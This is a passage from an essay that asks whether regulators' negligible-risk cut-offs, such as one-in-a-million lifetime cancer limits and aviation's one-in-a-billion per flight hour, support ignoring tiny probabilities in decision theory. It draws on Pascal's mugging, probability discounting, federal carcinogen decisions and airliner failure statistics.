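# Do Regulators' Cut-offs for Negligible Risk Justify Ignoring Tiny Probabilities?

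## The argument from regulators' cut-offs to ignoring tiny probabilities

A de minimis cut-off is a low probability below which a regulator treats a risk differently, usually by ignoring it. The phrase comes from a legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". The best-known cut-off in the United States is one in a million. Several federal agencies treat a pollutant or food additive more leniently if it raises an exposed person's chance of cancer by less than that.

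Philosophers of rational choice face a related problem. Under standard decision theory, people should count every possible outcome, however improbable. In some cases this seems absurd, because a minute chance of an enormous prize outweighs everything else. Some philosophers answer that a rational person may, or even must, treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Regulators appear to do this openly and under statute, so their conduct seems to support this view. That inference is the argument from regulatory practice. The argument matters a great deal for extinction-level risks, those whose bad outcome is the death of all or nearly all people, because someone who accepts it can concede that the stakes are enormous and still decline to act.

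### Expected value, fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry has money for one of two programmes. Programme A will certainly save one life. Programme B has a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million lives and will otherwise save nobody. The expected value of A is 1 life, and that of B is 0.000001 × 2,000,000, or 2 lives. A ministry that maximises expected value and counts every life equally therefore funds B, even though B will almost certainly save nobody. It would still fund B if the chance were one in a billion and the number of lives B might save were two billion.

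Fanaticism is the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure good if the possible payoff is large enough. The online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a formal version: for any probability *p* above zero and any finite value *u*, there is a larger value *U* such that a chance *p* of *U*, with nothing otherwise, is better than *u* for certain.

The standard case against fanaticism is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009 after informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a stranger asks you for a small sum of money and promises in return to give you, by magic, a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. You don't believe the stranger, but you can't rule the story out completely, so suppose you give it a probability of 1 in 100 quadrillion.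 The expected value of paying is then 10 happy days, which is worth more to you than the money. If you lower the probability further, the stranger can promise more days. The case resembles Pascal's wager on the existence of God, except that the wager relies on an infinite reward and every number in the mugging is finite.

Most people think that paying the mugger would be silly, but rejecting fanaticism also has consequences that are hard to accept. Kosonen illustrates this with a case from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. You have one year to live, and the devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 chance of ten happy years. He then offers 100 years at a probability 0.1% lower, then 1,000 years at a probability slightly lower again. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and barely reduces the probability, so each looks like an improvement. After some 50,000 swaps, you have a chance of about 2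 in 10²² of an unimaginably long life, and you will almost certainly die soon. To avoid this outcome, you must either refuse one particular swap or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Kosonen surveys further arguments on both sides and judges the debate inconclusive. Since intuitions are so divided, one might look to how careful institutions behave.

### Probability discounting

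Probability discounting, which treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero when making decisions, is three centuries older than the mugging. In the 1710s the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli noticed a problem with a game in which someone rolls a die until a six comes up and the prize, in one variant, doubles with every roll. In 1728 Gabriel Cramér simplified the game by replacing the die with a coin, flipped until it lands heads. In the modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out, heads on the first flip pays $2, heads on the second pays $4, heads on the third pays $8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8 and so on), so the sum is infinite. A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite fee for one game, despite a three in four chance of winning no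 more than $4. Bernoulli's answer was that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", and the philosopher Bradley Monton has named this policy Nicolausian discounting after him.

Two modern defenders of the policy differ in how much they claim. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends the stronger claim that we *should* discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the value of the possibilities attached to them. Nicholas J. J. Smith, in 2014 work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, makes the weaker claim that for any lottery in any decision, there is some probability threshold above zero below which the agent *need not* consider outcomes. Smith allows the threshold to differ between lotteries, because a single fixed threshold would let people ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events,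 even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about 39% if they are independent.

A permission to ignore tiny probabilities also doesn't imply that paying a fortune to play the coin game is a mistake; only a requirement to ignore them would. According to the encyclopedia entry, someone who follows Smith's principle may ignore the game's remote prizes, but may also count them and pay a fortune to play.

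In the simplest form of discounting, the decision maker assumes that every outcome below the threshold will not happen, readjusts the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and then maximises expected value as before. Try it on the health ministry. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, Programme B loses its only good outcome, its expected value drops to zero, and A wins. Monton's suggested threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, though Monton thinks the right figure is subjective within reason. One in a million is far above 1 in 2 quadrillion, so under Monton's rule Programme B keeps its good outcome and still beats A. The mugger at 1 in 100 quadrillion gets nothing. (Discounting has formal troubles of its own, for instance with outcomes that one can split into ever finer and less probable pieces.)

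### What counts as a de minimis cut-off

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has given the most careful account of what regulators do. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) defines a de minimis test broadly. A decision procedure contains one if it requires the decision maker to find out whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and makes the answer "relevant, in some way, to her choice". The outcome can be almost anything, such as one person's death from cancer, a flood of a given height, or the truth of a scientific model of how a poison acts. The threshold may be a number, or a phrase such as "reasonably certain" to cause no harm.

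Regulatory cut-offs work in different ways. Some procedures Adler describes permit a hazard below the threshold and ban it above. Others also permit it below the threshold, but above it they go on to a further stage, such as a comparison of costs and benefits. In a third design, the regulator applies some other rule, such as cost-benefit analysis, but leaves improbable outcomes out of the calculation. Only this third design has the same structure as probability discounting, which also removes improbable outcomes and then calculates as usual. The one-in-a-million cancer tests mostly have one of the first two designs. They sort hazards by whether they get attention, which can be sensible even for an agency that believes every probability counts, just as a hospital can triage patients while believing that minor injuries matter.

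Adler's definition also covers two different kinds of probability. A frequentist probability measures how often something happens in a class of cases, such as cancer among people who drank the same water. An epistemic probability measures somebody's degree of belief. According to Adler, the numerical tests that agencies apply to individual people use frequencies. The mugging uses degrees of belief, because nobody has a record of how often strangers with magical powers keep their promises.

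### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in full, the argument from regulatory practice looks like this.

1. Regulators treat harms whose probability falls below a small threshold as though that probability were zero.
2. Regulators act reasonably in doing so.
3. Whatever makes this reasonable for regulators also makes it reasonable for other decision makers, however much is at stake.
4. So probability discounting is reasonable.

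The argument needs different senses of "reasonable" for different conclusions. If the conclusion is that we *must* ignore tiny probabilities, premise 2 has to mean that a regulator who counted them would be making an error. If the conclusion is that we *may* ignore them, it is enough that regulators break no norm of rationality by leaving them out. The weakest conclusion is that ignoring them is not eccentric, since large and serious institutions do something similar, and so it can't be dismissed as something philosophers invented to escape a paradox. This conclusion is easy to accept, but it could be true even if regulators and philosophers are making the same mistake.

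Few people defend the argument explicitly, and the defenders of discounting who might be expected to use it argue on other grounds. Monton appeals to the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, and argues that people who maximise expected utility in such situations will, with high probability, needlessly end up poor and near death. Smith permits discounting because "infinite precision cannot be required" of anyone, so a norm telling us to ignore outcomes of probability zero must come with some tolerance around zero. Rethink Priorities' more recent *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* appeals to the uncertainty behind very low degrees of belief. Kosonen mentions de minimis principles in a footnote, as a related discussion. Other decision theorists have borrowed the regulators' term for their own theories, but they can represent a practice in a theory without endorsing it.

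The philosopher Martin Peterson probably comes closest to making this argument. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) reports that Peterson, in a 2002 article, finds any exact threshold arbitrary (why ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶?) and keeps a vague limit instead, on the ground that "no one seems to doubt" that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible. This is an appeal to what people agree on. Peterson defines a de minimis risk by probability alone, so read literally the definition would cover catastrophes too, but reviewers of Lundgren and Stefánsson's article thought it unfair to assume that Peterson meant the same limit for large and small harms. People do not agree on whether 10⁻⁶, the figure regulators favour, is negligible, and Peterson offers the vagueness of the limit as an explanation.

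So the explicit argument is rare, and none of these writers uses regulators to show that we *must* discount tiny probabilities. It is still worth testing, because it would supply a threshold that people actually use and some evidence that using it is workable, both of which the other defences lack.

The argument depends most on premise 3. A one-in-a-million chance of death for a single person is an expected loss of one millionth of a life. A regulator who maximised expected value and had other work to do would also ignore that risk, so we can't tell from the neglect whether regulators discount small probabilities or only small expected losses. A 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of losing a thousand quadrillion lives is two billion times smaller, but the expected loss is 500 lives. Monton's version of probability discounting treats anything below that probability as zero no matter how many lives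 are involved, and a rule for single deaths does not directly support such a policy.

### Buffon's 56-year-old and the missing premise

The attempt to infer a threshold from people's behaviour goes back to the French naturalist Buffon, who wrote in 1777 that some outcomes are so improbable that they are "morally impossible". To set the threshold, he considered a 56-year-old man who believes he is healthy. Such a man ignores the possibility that he will die within the next 24 hours, although the mortality tables of the time put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. Buffon concluded that anyone may disregard a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less.

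Kosonen recounts that the mathematician Condorcet arrived at 1 in 144,768 by a similar route. This is the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours, which Condorcet thought would worry nobody. His number is an increase in risk, whereas Buffon's is a total risk. People might well ignore a small increase in a danger they already live with, yet take notice of an equally small danger on its own.

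The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection to Buffon that, although men of 56 *do* ignore a probability, it does not follow that anybody *ought* to ignore it. The objection goes back to David Hume, who held that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Buffon could close the gap by adding the premise that people's everyday reactions to risk are always rational, but according to the entry, there is no reason to accept that premise, and psychologists would be unlikely to offer one.

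The argument from regulatory practice has the same gap at premise 2, but its defenders can fill it better than Buffon could. Regulators employ specialists, must justify their decisions to courts and legislatures, and have applied some of these thresholds for decades. Defenders could therefore propose the weaker premise that when experts who answer for their decisions have kept a practice through long experience, that is some evidence that the practice is sound. This premise is reasonable, and it turns the argument from a bad deduction into possible evidence for its conclusion.

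How much evidence regulators' practice provides depends on what their expertise and experience are about. A toxicologist's knowledge of how a chemical behaves in the liver does not specially qualify them to decide whether a rational agent should maximise expected value. Answering to a legislature can strengthen or weaken the evidence, because the legislature may have written the threshold into the statute, in which case the agency is following an instruction. Experience is the weakest of the three. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Weinberg defends a cut-off for radiation that Weinberg proposed in 1978 with Howard Adler (not the legal scholar whose definition appears above). Weinberg argues that people need not worry about a man-made exposure that is small next to the natural background, since the natural dose cannot have been very harmful if "the race has survived". Weinberg adds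 that the harm from the small extra dose, if there is any, can never be determined. If so, decades of use without conspicuous harm have not tested the threshold, since everyone expected that result.

Weinberg's argument has the same form as Buffon's, but it appeals to the human species instead of a 56-year-old. Lundgren and Stefánsson object to natural-background thresholds for the same reason, that such thresholds derive an ought from an is. They also repeat two simpler objections from Peterson, that radon is natural but still dangerous, and that some hazards have no natural counterpart to compare them with. Weinberg concedes that any such level will be "somewhat arbitrary", but defends having one mainly as a way to avoid endless dispute.

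Actual practice can also be used to argue for the opposite conclusion. In "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", Lewis (2023) argues that because people and institutions routinely act to prevent, mitigate or insure against one-in-a-million risks, probabilities of that size should not trigger worries about Pascal's mugging. If conduct is evidence of rationality, the behaviour of people who insure against such risks counts as much as that of regulators who disregard them.

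### One in a million, but per what?

The proposed thresholds are nowhere near each other. Monton's figure is the smallest, and the table gives the others as multiples of it.

| Threshold | Source | What the figure measures | Multiple of Monton's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | one man's chance of dying in the next day | 200 billion |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | the difference between two men's chances of dying in the next day | 14 billion |
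| 1 in 1 million | many US cancer rules | an exposed person's added lifetime chance of cancer | 2 billion |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | a possibility within one decision | 1 |

Even if regulators can ignore a risk of one in a million, it doesn't follow that the rest of us can ignore something two billion times less likely. It would follow if only the probability differed, but the cases that trouble philosophers at 1 in 2 quadrillion also have colossal stakes. Adopting the regulators' own cut-off would go much further than Monton wants, since people would then disregard risks that they sensibly insure against.

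The third column raises a different problem. Adler separates the chance of an event within a set period from the chance that it ever happens, and a simple probability from an incremental one. Suppose Jim has a 0.01 chance of cancer without exposure to some toxin and a 0.0101 chance with it. Exposure adds only one in ten thousand, so a threshold of one in a thousand would let a regulator ignore the increment but not the simple probability. The choice of period matters even more. A healthy 56-year-old who follows Buffon and ignores a 1-in-10,000 chance of death every morning has, by the end of the year, ignored a chance of about 3.5%. Many men who never think about dying today have still bought life insurance to cover a longer period.

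A one-in-a-million risk can also be restated for a different period. Spread evenly over a seventy-year life, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk is 1 in 70 million per year, or roughly 1 in 26 billion per day. Measured per day, Buffon's threshold is about 2.5 million times higher than the regulators', although the figures in the table differ only by a factor of 100. The gap between the regulators' threshold and Monton's also shrinks, from a factor of two billion to about 78,000, even though the danger is the same and only the period used to state it has changed.

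The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have pointed out that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seatbelt or a cycle helmet, though both are precautions against very improbable harms. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that people wear seatbelts to reduce their overall risk, so the habit does not show that they would make sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance. A driver who faced a one-in-a-million risk of death on each trip and made 20,000 trips would run a total risk of about 1 in 50. Whether that driver is responding to a tiny probability or a considerable one depends on whether the decision is about a single trip or the habit.

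The plausibility of a cut-off also depends on how many people face the risk. Some writers have treated any probability below 10⁻⁴ as de minimis. Lundgren and Stefánsson find that obviously wrong for the world as it is, but much less so for a tiny population. Among 100 people, a fatal risk of 10⁻⁴ each means an expected 0.01 deaths. They then imagine a world of 10²⁰ people and apply Peterson's figure of 10⁻¹², which no one seems to doubt. If each person faced a fatal risk of that size, the expected number of deaths would be a hundred million.

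## One-in-a-million cancer limits and large exposed populations

A one-in-a-million cancer limit applies to individual risk, the probability that a given source harms a given exposed person. It does not limit population risk, the expected number of people harmed among all those exposed, because the same small individual risk can apply to everyone in a village or in a whole country.

### Whose risk, and what the line decides

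The one-in-a-million limit began at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a way to define zero. Congress had banned food additives that cause cancer, but let farmers give carcinogenic drugs to livestock if "no residue" remained in the meat. That exception became harder to apply as chemists learned to detect traces at parts per billion. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, regulators had once ignored such traces because nobody could find them. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) recount in *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* that the FDA proposed in 1973 to count a residue as none if it added no more than 1 in 100 million to a person's lifetime chance of cancer. A few years later it adopted a more cautious model of how cancer depends on dose, and relaxed the limit to one in a million. Econlib describes the aim as a number "essentially equivalent to zero", and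 notes that one in a million is roughly anyone's chance of dying in any given hour. The FDA was therefore looking for a workable way to apply an absolute ban, which did not let it weigh a drug's risks against its benefits.

Other agencies took up the number for other purposes. Adler gives these examples.

| Programme | Whose risk counts | Line (added lifetime cancer risk) | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
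| Hazardous air pollutants | the most exposed person | 1 in 1 million | above it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers stricter emission standards |
| Abandoned waste sites | a person with "reasonable maximum exposure" | 1 in 1 million | below it, the EPA does not require a clean-up |
| Food additives outside the absolute ban | a consumer at the 90th percentile | 1 in 1 million | the FDA licenses additives so that the risk stays at or below it |
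| Workplace carcinogens | a worker exposed for a whole working life | 1 in 1,000 | the workplace regulator, OSHA, does not act on risks substantially below it |

Exceeding the one-in-a-million limit seldom leads directly to a ban. Sadowitz and Graham report that, for air pollutants, the EPA protects the most exposed person against risks above 1 in 10,000 regardless of cost. It then tries to reduce the risk to one in a million for as many people as possible, taking cost into account.

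A current dispute over ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas that companies use to sterilise medical devices, shows that whether a risk exceeds the one-in-a-million limit can depend on the estimate of a chemical's potency. In 2016 the EPA put the gas's potency at about 60 times the value it had used in its 2006 review of sterilising plants. A neighbour whose estimated risk had been 1 in 10 million would now have an estimated risk of 6 in a million, which is above the limit. The EPA tightened its standards in 2024. In March 2026 it proposed to withdraw the risk-based ones, arguing that the law permits only one such review per industry and that the 2016 value is too uncertain, according to *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers* (Vargas, 2026). The EPA also cites the need for a stable supply of medical devices. The Environmental Protection Network,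 a group of former agency staff, replies in *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026) that the statute requires standards whenever the most exposed person's added risk is at least one in a million.

The workplace figure is a thousand times laxer and stems from a 1980 Supreme Court ruling that OSHA must show a risk to be "significant" before regulating it. Justice Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a risk of 1 in 1,000 significant but could not consider a risk of 1 in a billion significant, and he left everything in between to the agency. OSHA settled on a figure near 1 in 1,000. If a million workers each face a tenth of that risk, 1 in 10,000, about 100 of them will die, so the improbability of deaths can't justify leaving the hazard alone.

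### From one person's risk to a number of deaths

*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives the example of a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. Among 1,000 people, that is 0.001 expected deaths a year, or one every thousand years. Among 230 million people, the US population at the time, it is 230 expected deaths a year. An agency that looks only at individual risk would treat both cases the same.

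Agencies state the cancer limits per lifetime. The table converts a lifetime risk of one in a million, assuming seventy-year lives, equal exposure and independent risks. Its middle three rows use the populations in *Against "individual risk"* (Adler 2005): people who live near a waste dump, workers in certain industries, and people who drink from a contaminated water supply.

| People exposed | Expected deaths over their lifetimes | As a rate | Chance of at least one death |
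|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | one per 70,000 years | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | one per 7,000 years | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | one per 70 years | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | 1.4 a year | all but certain |
| 230 million | 230 | 3.3 a year | all but certain |

In the last row, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A regulator who ignores this chemical ignores a small number of nearly certain deaths, in a population so large that nobody can tell beforehand who will die.

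The mugger's offer is nothing like this. It is one improbable outcome, and if you refuse it you will almost certainly have lost nothing. A closer match would be a single disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 230 million people. Each person's risk is again one in a million, and the expected number of deaths is again 230, but in all probability nobody dies. Now take someone who practises probability discounting with a threshold just above one in a million. This person drops the disaster from the calculation. They can't drop the chemical, because the probability that at least a hundred people will die of it is extremely close to one. To make those deaths disappear they would have to go through the population name by name, round each person's death down to zero, and never add up the results. (Lundgren and Stefánsson object to de minimis principles on the ground that they can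 ignore a sure death.)

The calculation treats one in a million as a known frequency, but agencies' figures are usually upper limits. Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is a 1% chance that a chemical causes cancer at low doses, and that if it does, each exposed person's risk is 1 in 10,000. Each person's overall probability is still one in a million and the expected number of deaths among 230 million people is still 230, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that about 23,000 people do. Ignoring this chemical is closer to ignoring an improbable outcome, though 1% is hardly a Pascalian probability. According to Adler, agencies have generally resisted averaging over rival scientific models in this way. They tend to pick a cautious model and report the highest risk it supports. When the FDA gave a figure of 1,200 cancer deaths a year for the sweetener saccharin, it meant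 between zero and 1,200.

### What 132 federal decisions depended on

Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, examined how agencies acted in practice. They collected 132 federal decisions on carcinogens from published notices and supporting documents, including cases in which an agency considered a rule and dropped it. For each decision, they recorded whichever of three estimates were available to officials: the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the expected number of cancer deaths a year. They took the estimates at face value because they were studying how officials responded to them.

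Agencies' decisions followed two thresholds of individual risk, and both fell as the expected number of deaths in the exposed population rose. Where few deaths were expected, agencies always acted on risks above about 4 in 1,000 and never on risks below 1 in 10,000. As expected deaths approached 250 a year, the upper threshold fell to about 3 in 10,000. For exposures of the entire US population, the lower threshold fell to one in a million. Between the thresholds, agencies regulated substances when doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved, and did not regulate the more expensive ones. This cost pattern is less certain because Travis and colleagues had cost figures for only 23 chemicals. Above the upper threshold, agencies acted regardless of cost.

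The individual risk at the lower boundary moved by a factor of 100 depending on how many people were exposed, but it should have stayed the same if officials had been discounting small probabilities. The reasons agencies gave also suggest that they were not doing so, since their main explanation for inaction was that population risk was insignificant. When the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from elemental phosphorus plants, it conceded that the "relatively high risk" to the most exposed individuals might well have led to regulation if that had been the only criterion, but weighed it against the low total risk to the population and other factors such as cost.

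Even someone who never discounts small probabilities would often do nothing about a tiny risk. At $2 million per life, preventing one death per 70,000 years, as in the first row of the table above, is worth about $29 a year, and any regulation would cost more than that. Preventing the 3.3 deaths a year in the last row is worth about $6.6 million a year, which might justify substantial regulation.

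Still, the agencies did not strictly maximise expected value. The exposed populations in the study ranged from 9,700 to 230 million, a factor of about 24,000. If only expected deaths had mattered, and exposure had been equal, the tolerated individual risk should have fallen by the same factor, but it fell by a factor of only 100. Agencies therefore tolerated more total deaths when the deaths were spread across the country. Travis and colleagues also found no strong correlation between regulation and the size of the exposed population alone. This is not very surprising, because a factory may expose one neighbour heavily and a million other people hardly at all. The always-act boundary is also hard to reconcile with maximising expected value, which would allow even a large individual risk to remain if removing it cost enough.

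The evidence also comes mostly from one period. Only six of the decisions used to draw the boundaries predate 1980. Before then, according to the article, there was general agreement on one in a million whatever the size of the population, which looks more like a fixed probability threshold. Sadowitz and Graham, writing eight years after the article, were much less impressed by the agencies' consistency. They found levels from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million in use for various purposes, and attributed the variation partly to strong personalities and bureaucratic factors. The decisions in Travis's sample look to me like rough expected-value reasoning with extra protection for people at high risk, but they did not come from a single theory.

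### What laypeople call negligible

Finkel and Johnson surveyed laypeople about what level of risk they would ignore, which neither the statutes nor the agencies' records show. Their 2023 article in *Human and Ecological Risk Assessment* reports two surveys, with 1,350 respondents in all. In the risk survey, respondents imagined a consumer product that could cause a rare, rapidly fatal disease. They named a lifetime probability of death too small to spend a moment thinking about, and one they would strongly object to ever having to face. Answers varied widely, but the central ones were 1 in 770,000 for the negligible risk and 1 in 570 for the intolerable one. A separate sample answered parallel questions about the cost of regulation, and the central answers were $25 a year for a negligible cost and $775 for an intolerable one.

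The first figure is very close to one in a million. Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, admires the project but doubts that respondents could handle the question. In the risk survey, 30% of respondents got none of four elementary probability questions right, and another 43% got only one or two. The wording also presupposed that a risk above zero can be "effectively zero", which is part of what is in dispute. People also choose to buy consumer products, usually for some benefit, but don't choose to live downwind of an incinerator.

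Shrader-Frechette's most serious worry is that small risks add up. The survey reminded respondents of this but gave them no idea of the scale. Shrader-Frechette cites an estimate that the median number of toxic chemicals in an American's body is 1,800. Not every chemical detectable in blood does harm, but if each of the 1,800 carried a risk of 1 in 770,000, the total risk would be roughly 1 in 430, which is higher than the level respondents to the same survey judged intolerable.

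Even taken at face value, the result has the same limits as Buffon's example of the 56-year-old, because it covers only what people disregard when a single life is in danger. Respondents did not say whether a government may disregard 230 deaths, or whether they would ignore the same probability if many more lives depended on it.

### Fairness to each person

Defenders of individual limits can reply that the limits should be judged by the risk each person bears, not by total deaths. They can argue that if the most exposed person's risk is one in a million, nobody has a serious complaint, so the policy treats everyone acceptably. Finkel and Johnson show a similar concern for individuals when they object that standard cost-benefit analysis would reject a policy that made 100 million people pay $1 each to remove a 1 in 100 risk of death from 1,000 others. The policy costs $10 million per expected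 death prevented, but it spares some people a grave danger at a price that nobody else would notice.

The philosophical basis for this reply is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this view, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that no one can reasonably reject. One natural way to apply the test is to compare objections one person at a time, without adding them up. Scanlon's best-known example shows the appeal of this approach. A worker in a television transmitter room is suffering agonising electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Their annoyance should not outweigh his pain, however many viewers there are.

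Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses cases from Michael Otsuka in which a government must either cause one man, Bob Johnson, to lose a leg or expose 40 million Californians to a hazard. In the first case, the hazard is a dust cloud that will kill exactly one Californian, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody can identify in time. Steuwer argues that this person has a full complaint against death because their identity is already settled, even though no one knows it and each Californian's apparent risk of 1 in 40 million would support only a trivial complaint. In the second case, a giant roulette wheel picks the victim at random. Steuwer thinks the government may impose this risk because no particular person was ever certain to die, while Otsuka's intuition is that it should still spare the Californians. In a third case, 40 million guns each have an independent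 1 in 40 million chance of firing, so there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies and a 26% chance that at least two do.

So whether a cancer limit leaves anyone with a serious complaint may depend on how the chemical works. If it kills people with a particular mutation, the case resembles the dust cloud, and the fairness defence fails on Steuwer's view. If chance damage to a cell decides who falls ill, the case is closer to the guns, and the defence is stronger.

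Adler objects that a probability threshold ignores the reason for imposing a risk. Adler imagines a polluter whose chemical benefits nobody and kills only people with a very rare mutation, one of whom dies. If everyone's risk was below the threshold, a rule with a cut-off would clear the polluter, which seems wrong. It takes a sufficient benefit to justify exposing people to danger, and judging that requires comparing benefits with harms.

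In Adler's numerical example, a polluting process saves $70 million a year, is expected to kill 10 people a year and imposes individual risks as high as 1 in 10,000. At $6 million per life, the savings are only 7/6 of the harm, and anyone who takes rights seriously will demand a larger margin than that. If the risks fall a hundredfold and the savings stay the same, the ratio of savings to harm rises to 700/6 and the process may become acceptable. If the savings also fall a hundredfold, the ratio is 7/6 again and the process is still wrong, although the highest individual risk is now one in a million.

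The fairness defence explains why regulators look at the most exposed person, and why the agencies in Travis's sample removed the highest individual risks regardless of cost. These are reasons to act on risks above a line. The defence justifies ignoring every risk below the line only if small complaints never count, and Adler's example of the polluter is a reason to doubt that.

Even if this defence succeeds completely, it is a principle about how to treat different people, and it does not support probability discounting. A contractualist who calls a 1 in 40 million chance of death a trivial complaint has multiplied the badness of death by its probability, which is what expected value requires within a single life. The complaint grows as the harm to that person gets worse, and there is no threshold at which it vanishes. The principle also treats the chemical that will kill about 230 people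 and the disaster that will almost certainly kill nobody alike, because each person's risk is one in a million in both cases, whereas probability discounting treats them in opposite ways. In Pascal's mugging, the person who would hand over the money would also receive the happy days, so a principle of fairness has no competing complaints to compare.

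## One in a billion per flight hour and repeated exposure in aviation

Small risks add up over time as well as across a population. An airliner makes thousands of flights, and a failure that is very unlikely on any one flight may be likely over the life of a fleet. Aviation regulators therefore use a much smaller number than the one in a million used in cancer rules. A failure that would bring down an airliner should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

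### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves airliner designs, requires any "catastrophic failure condition" to be "extremely improbable". Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines both terms. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to occur during the total operating life of all aircraft of that type, which corresponds to an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. European guidance uses the same terms and values.

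The British Civil Aviation Authority worked out the figure from its standards for Concorde, which date from the 1960s.

1. It put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
2. It estimated that 10% of these accidents resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit for all such hazards together of 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷.
3. Adding up every hazard in an aircraft to check this total was impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

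The authority reached its figure by dividing up a total accident rate. If it had assumed 1,000 failure conditions, the same reasoning would have produced 10⁻¹⁰. No step depends on a view about when a probability becomes too small to matter.

The limit also varies with the harm. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen as often as once in 1,000 flight hours, while one that could kill a small number of passengers must stay at or below about 10⁻⁷. Probability discounting in its simplest form has one threshold for every outcome, however bad. (The aviation scale does stop at two deaths, so the same limit covers two deaths and three hundred, whereas some nuclear regulators set stricter limits for larger accidents.)

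For single failures, the FAA does the opposite of discounting and in effect rounds tiny probabilities up to one. Manufacturers must assume that any one component will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and must design the aircraft to survive the failure. They may leave a failure out of the analysis if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur. This exception is the closest the guidance comes to probability discounting, but the FAA forbids using probabilistic methods to apply it. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough by itself if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

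Such calculations can miss failures that stay hidden until a second one occurs. The new guidance accompanies an FAA rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). According to the rule, insufficient standards for these hidden failures had contributed to some past accidents and incidents. The rule limits the likelihood of catastrophic combinations of two failures when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight.

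### A year of world flying

Suppose an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million and *n* is a million, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 63%. If *p* is one in a billion and *n* is still a million, that chance is only about 0.1%.

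Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 78.3 million flight hours and 33.1 million departures by commercial jets in 2025, an average of about 2.4 hours per flight. The table applies the formula to a single failure condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and then to an aircraft with a hundred such conditions.

| Exposure | Flight hours | Chance of at least one catastrophe from one condition | From a hundred conditions |
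|---|---|---|---|
| One average flight | 2.4 | 1 in 420 million | 1 in 4.2 million |
| A passenger's 500 flights over a lifetime | 1,180 | 1 in 850,000 | 1 in 8,500 |
| All jets in 2025 | 78.3 million | 7.5% | 99.96% |
| All jets since 1959 | 1.97 billion | 86% | all but certain |

If every jet had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions at the limit, the world could expect almost eight catastrophes a year from aircraft systems alone. The actual record is better. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports eight fatal accidents from all causes in 2025, half of them involving turboprops, and an average of one per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. Boeing, which counts more narrowly, reports 31 fatal jet accidents in ten years. Most systems must therefore be much safer than the limit, and the FAA says its numbers are not accident-rate goals. At the rate the British started from,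 one severe accident per million hours, jets would now have about 78 a year.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which they aren't if engineers have misjudged a part used in every aircraft of a type. The Boeing 737 MAX had two fatal crashes within five months, in 2018 and 2019, after the same flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. For a new design, the chance that the calculation is wrong can be much greater than one in a billion.

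### Policies and single choices

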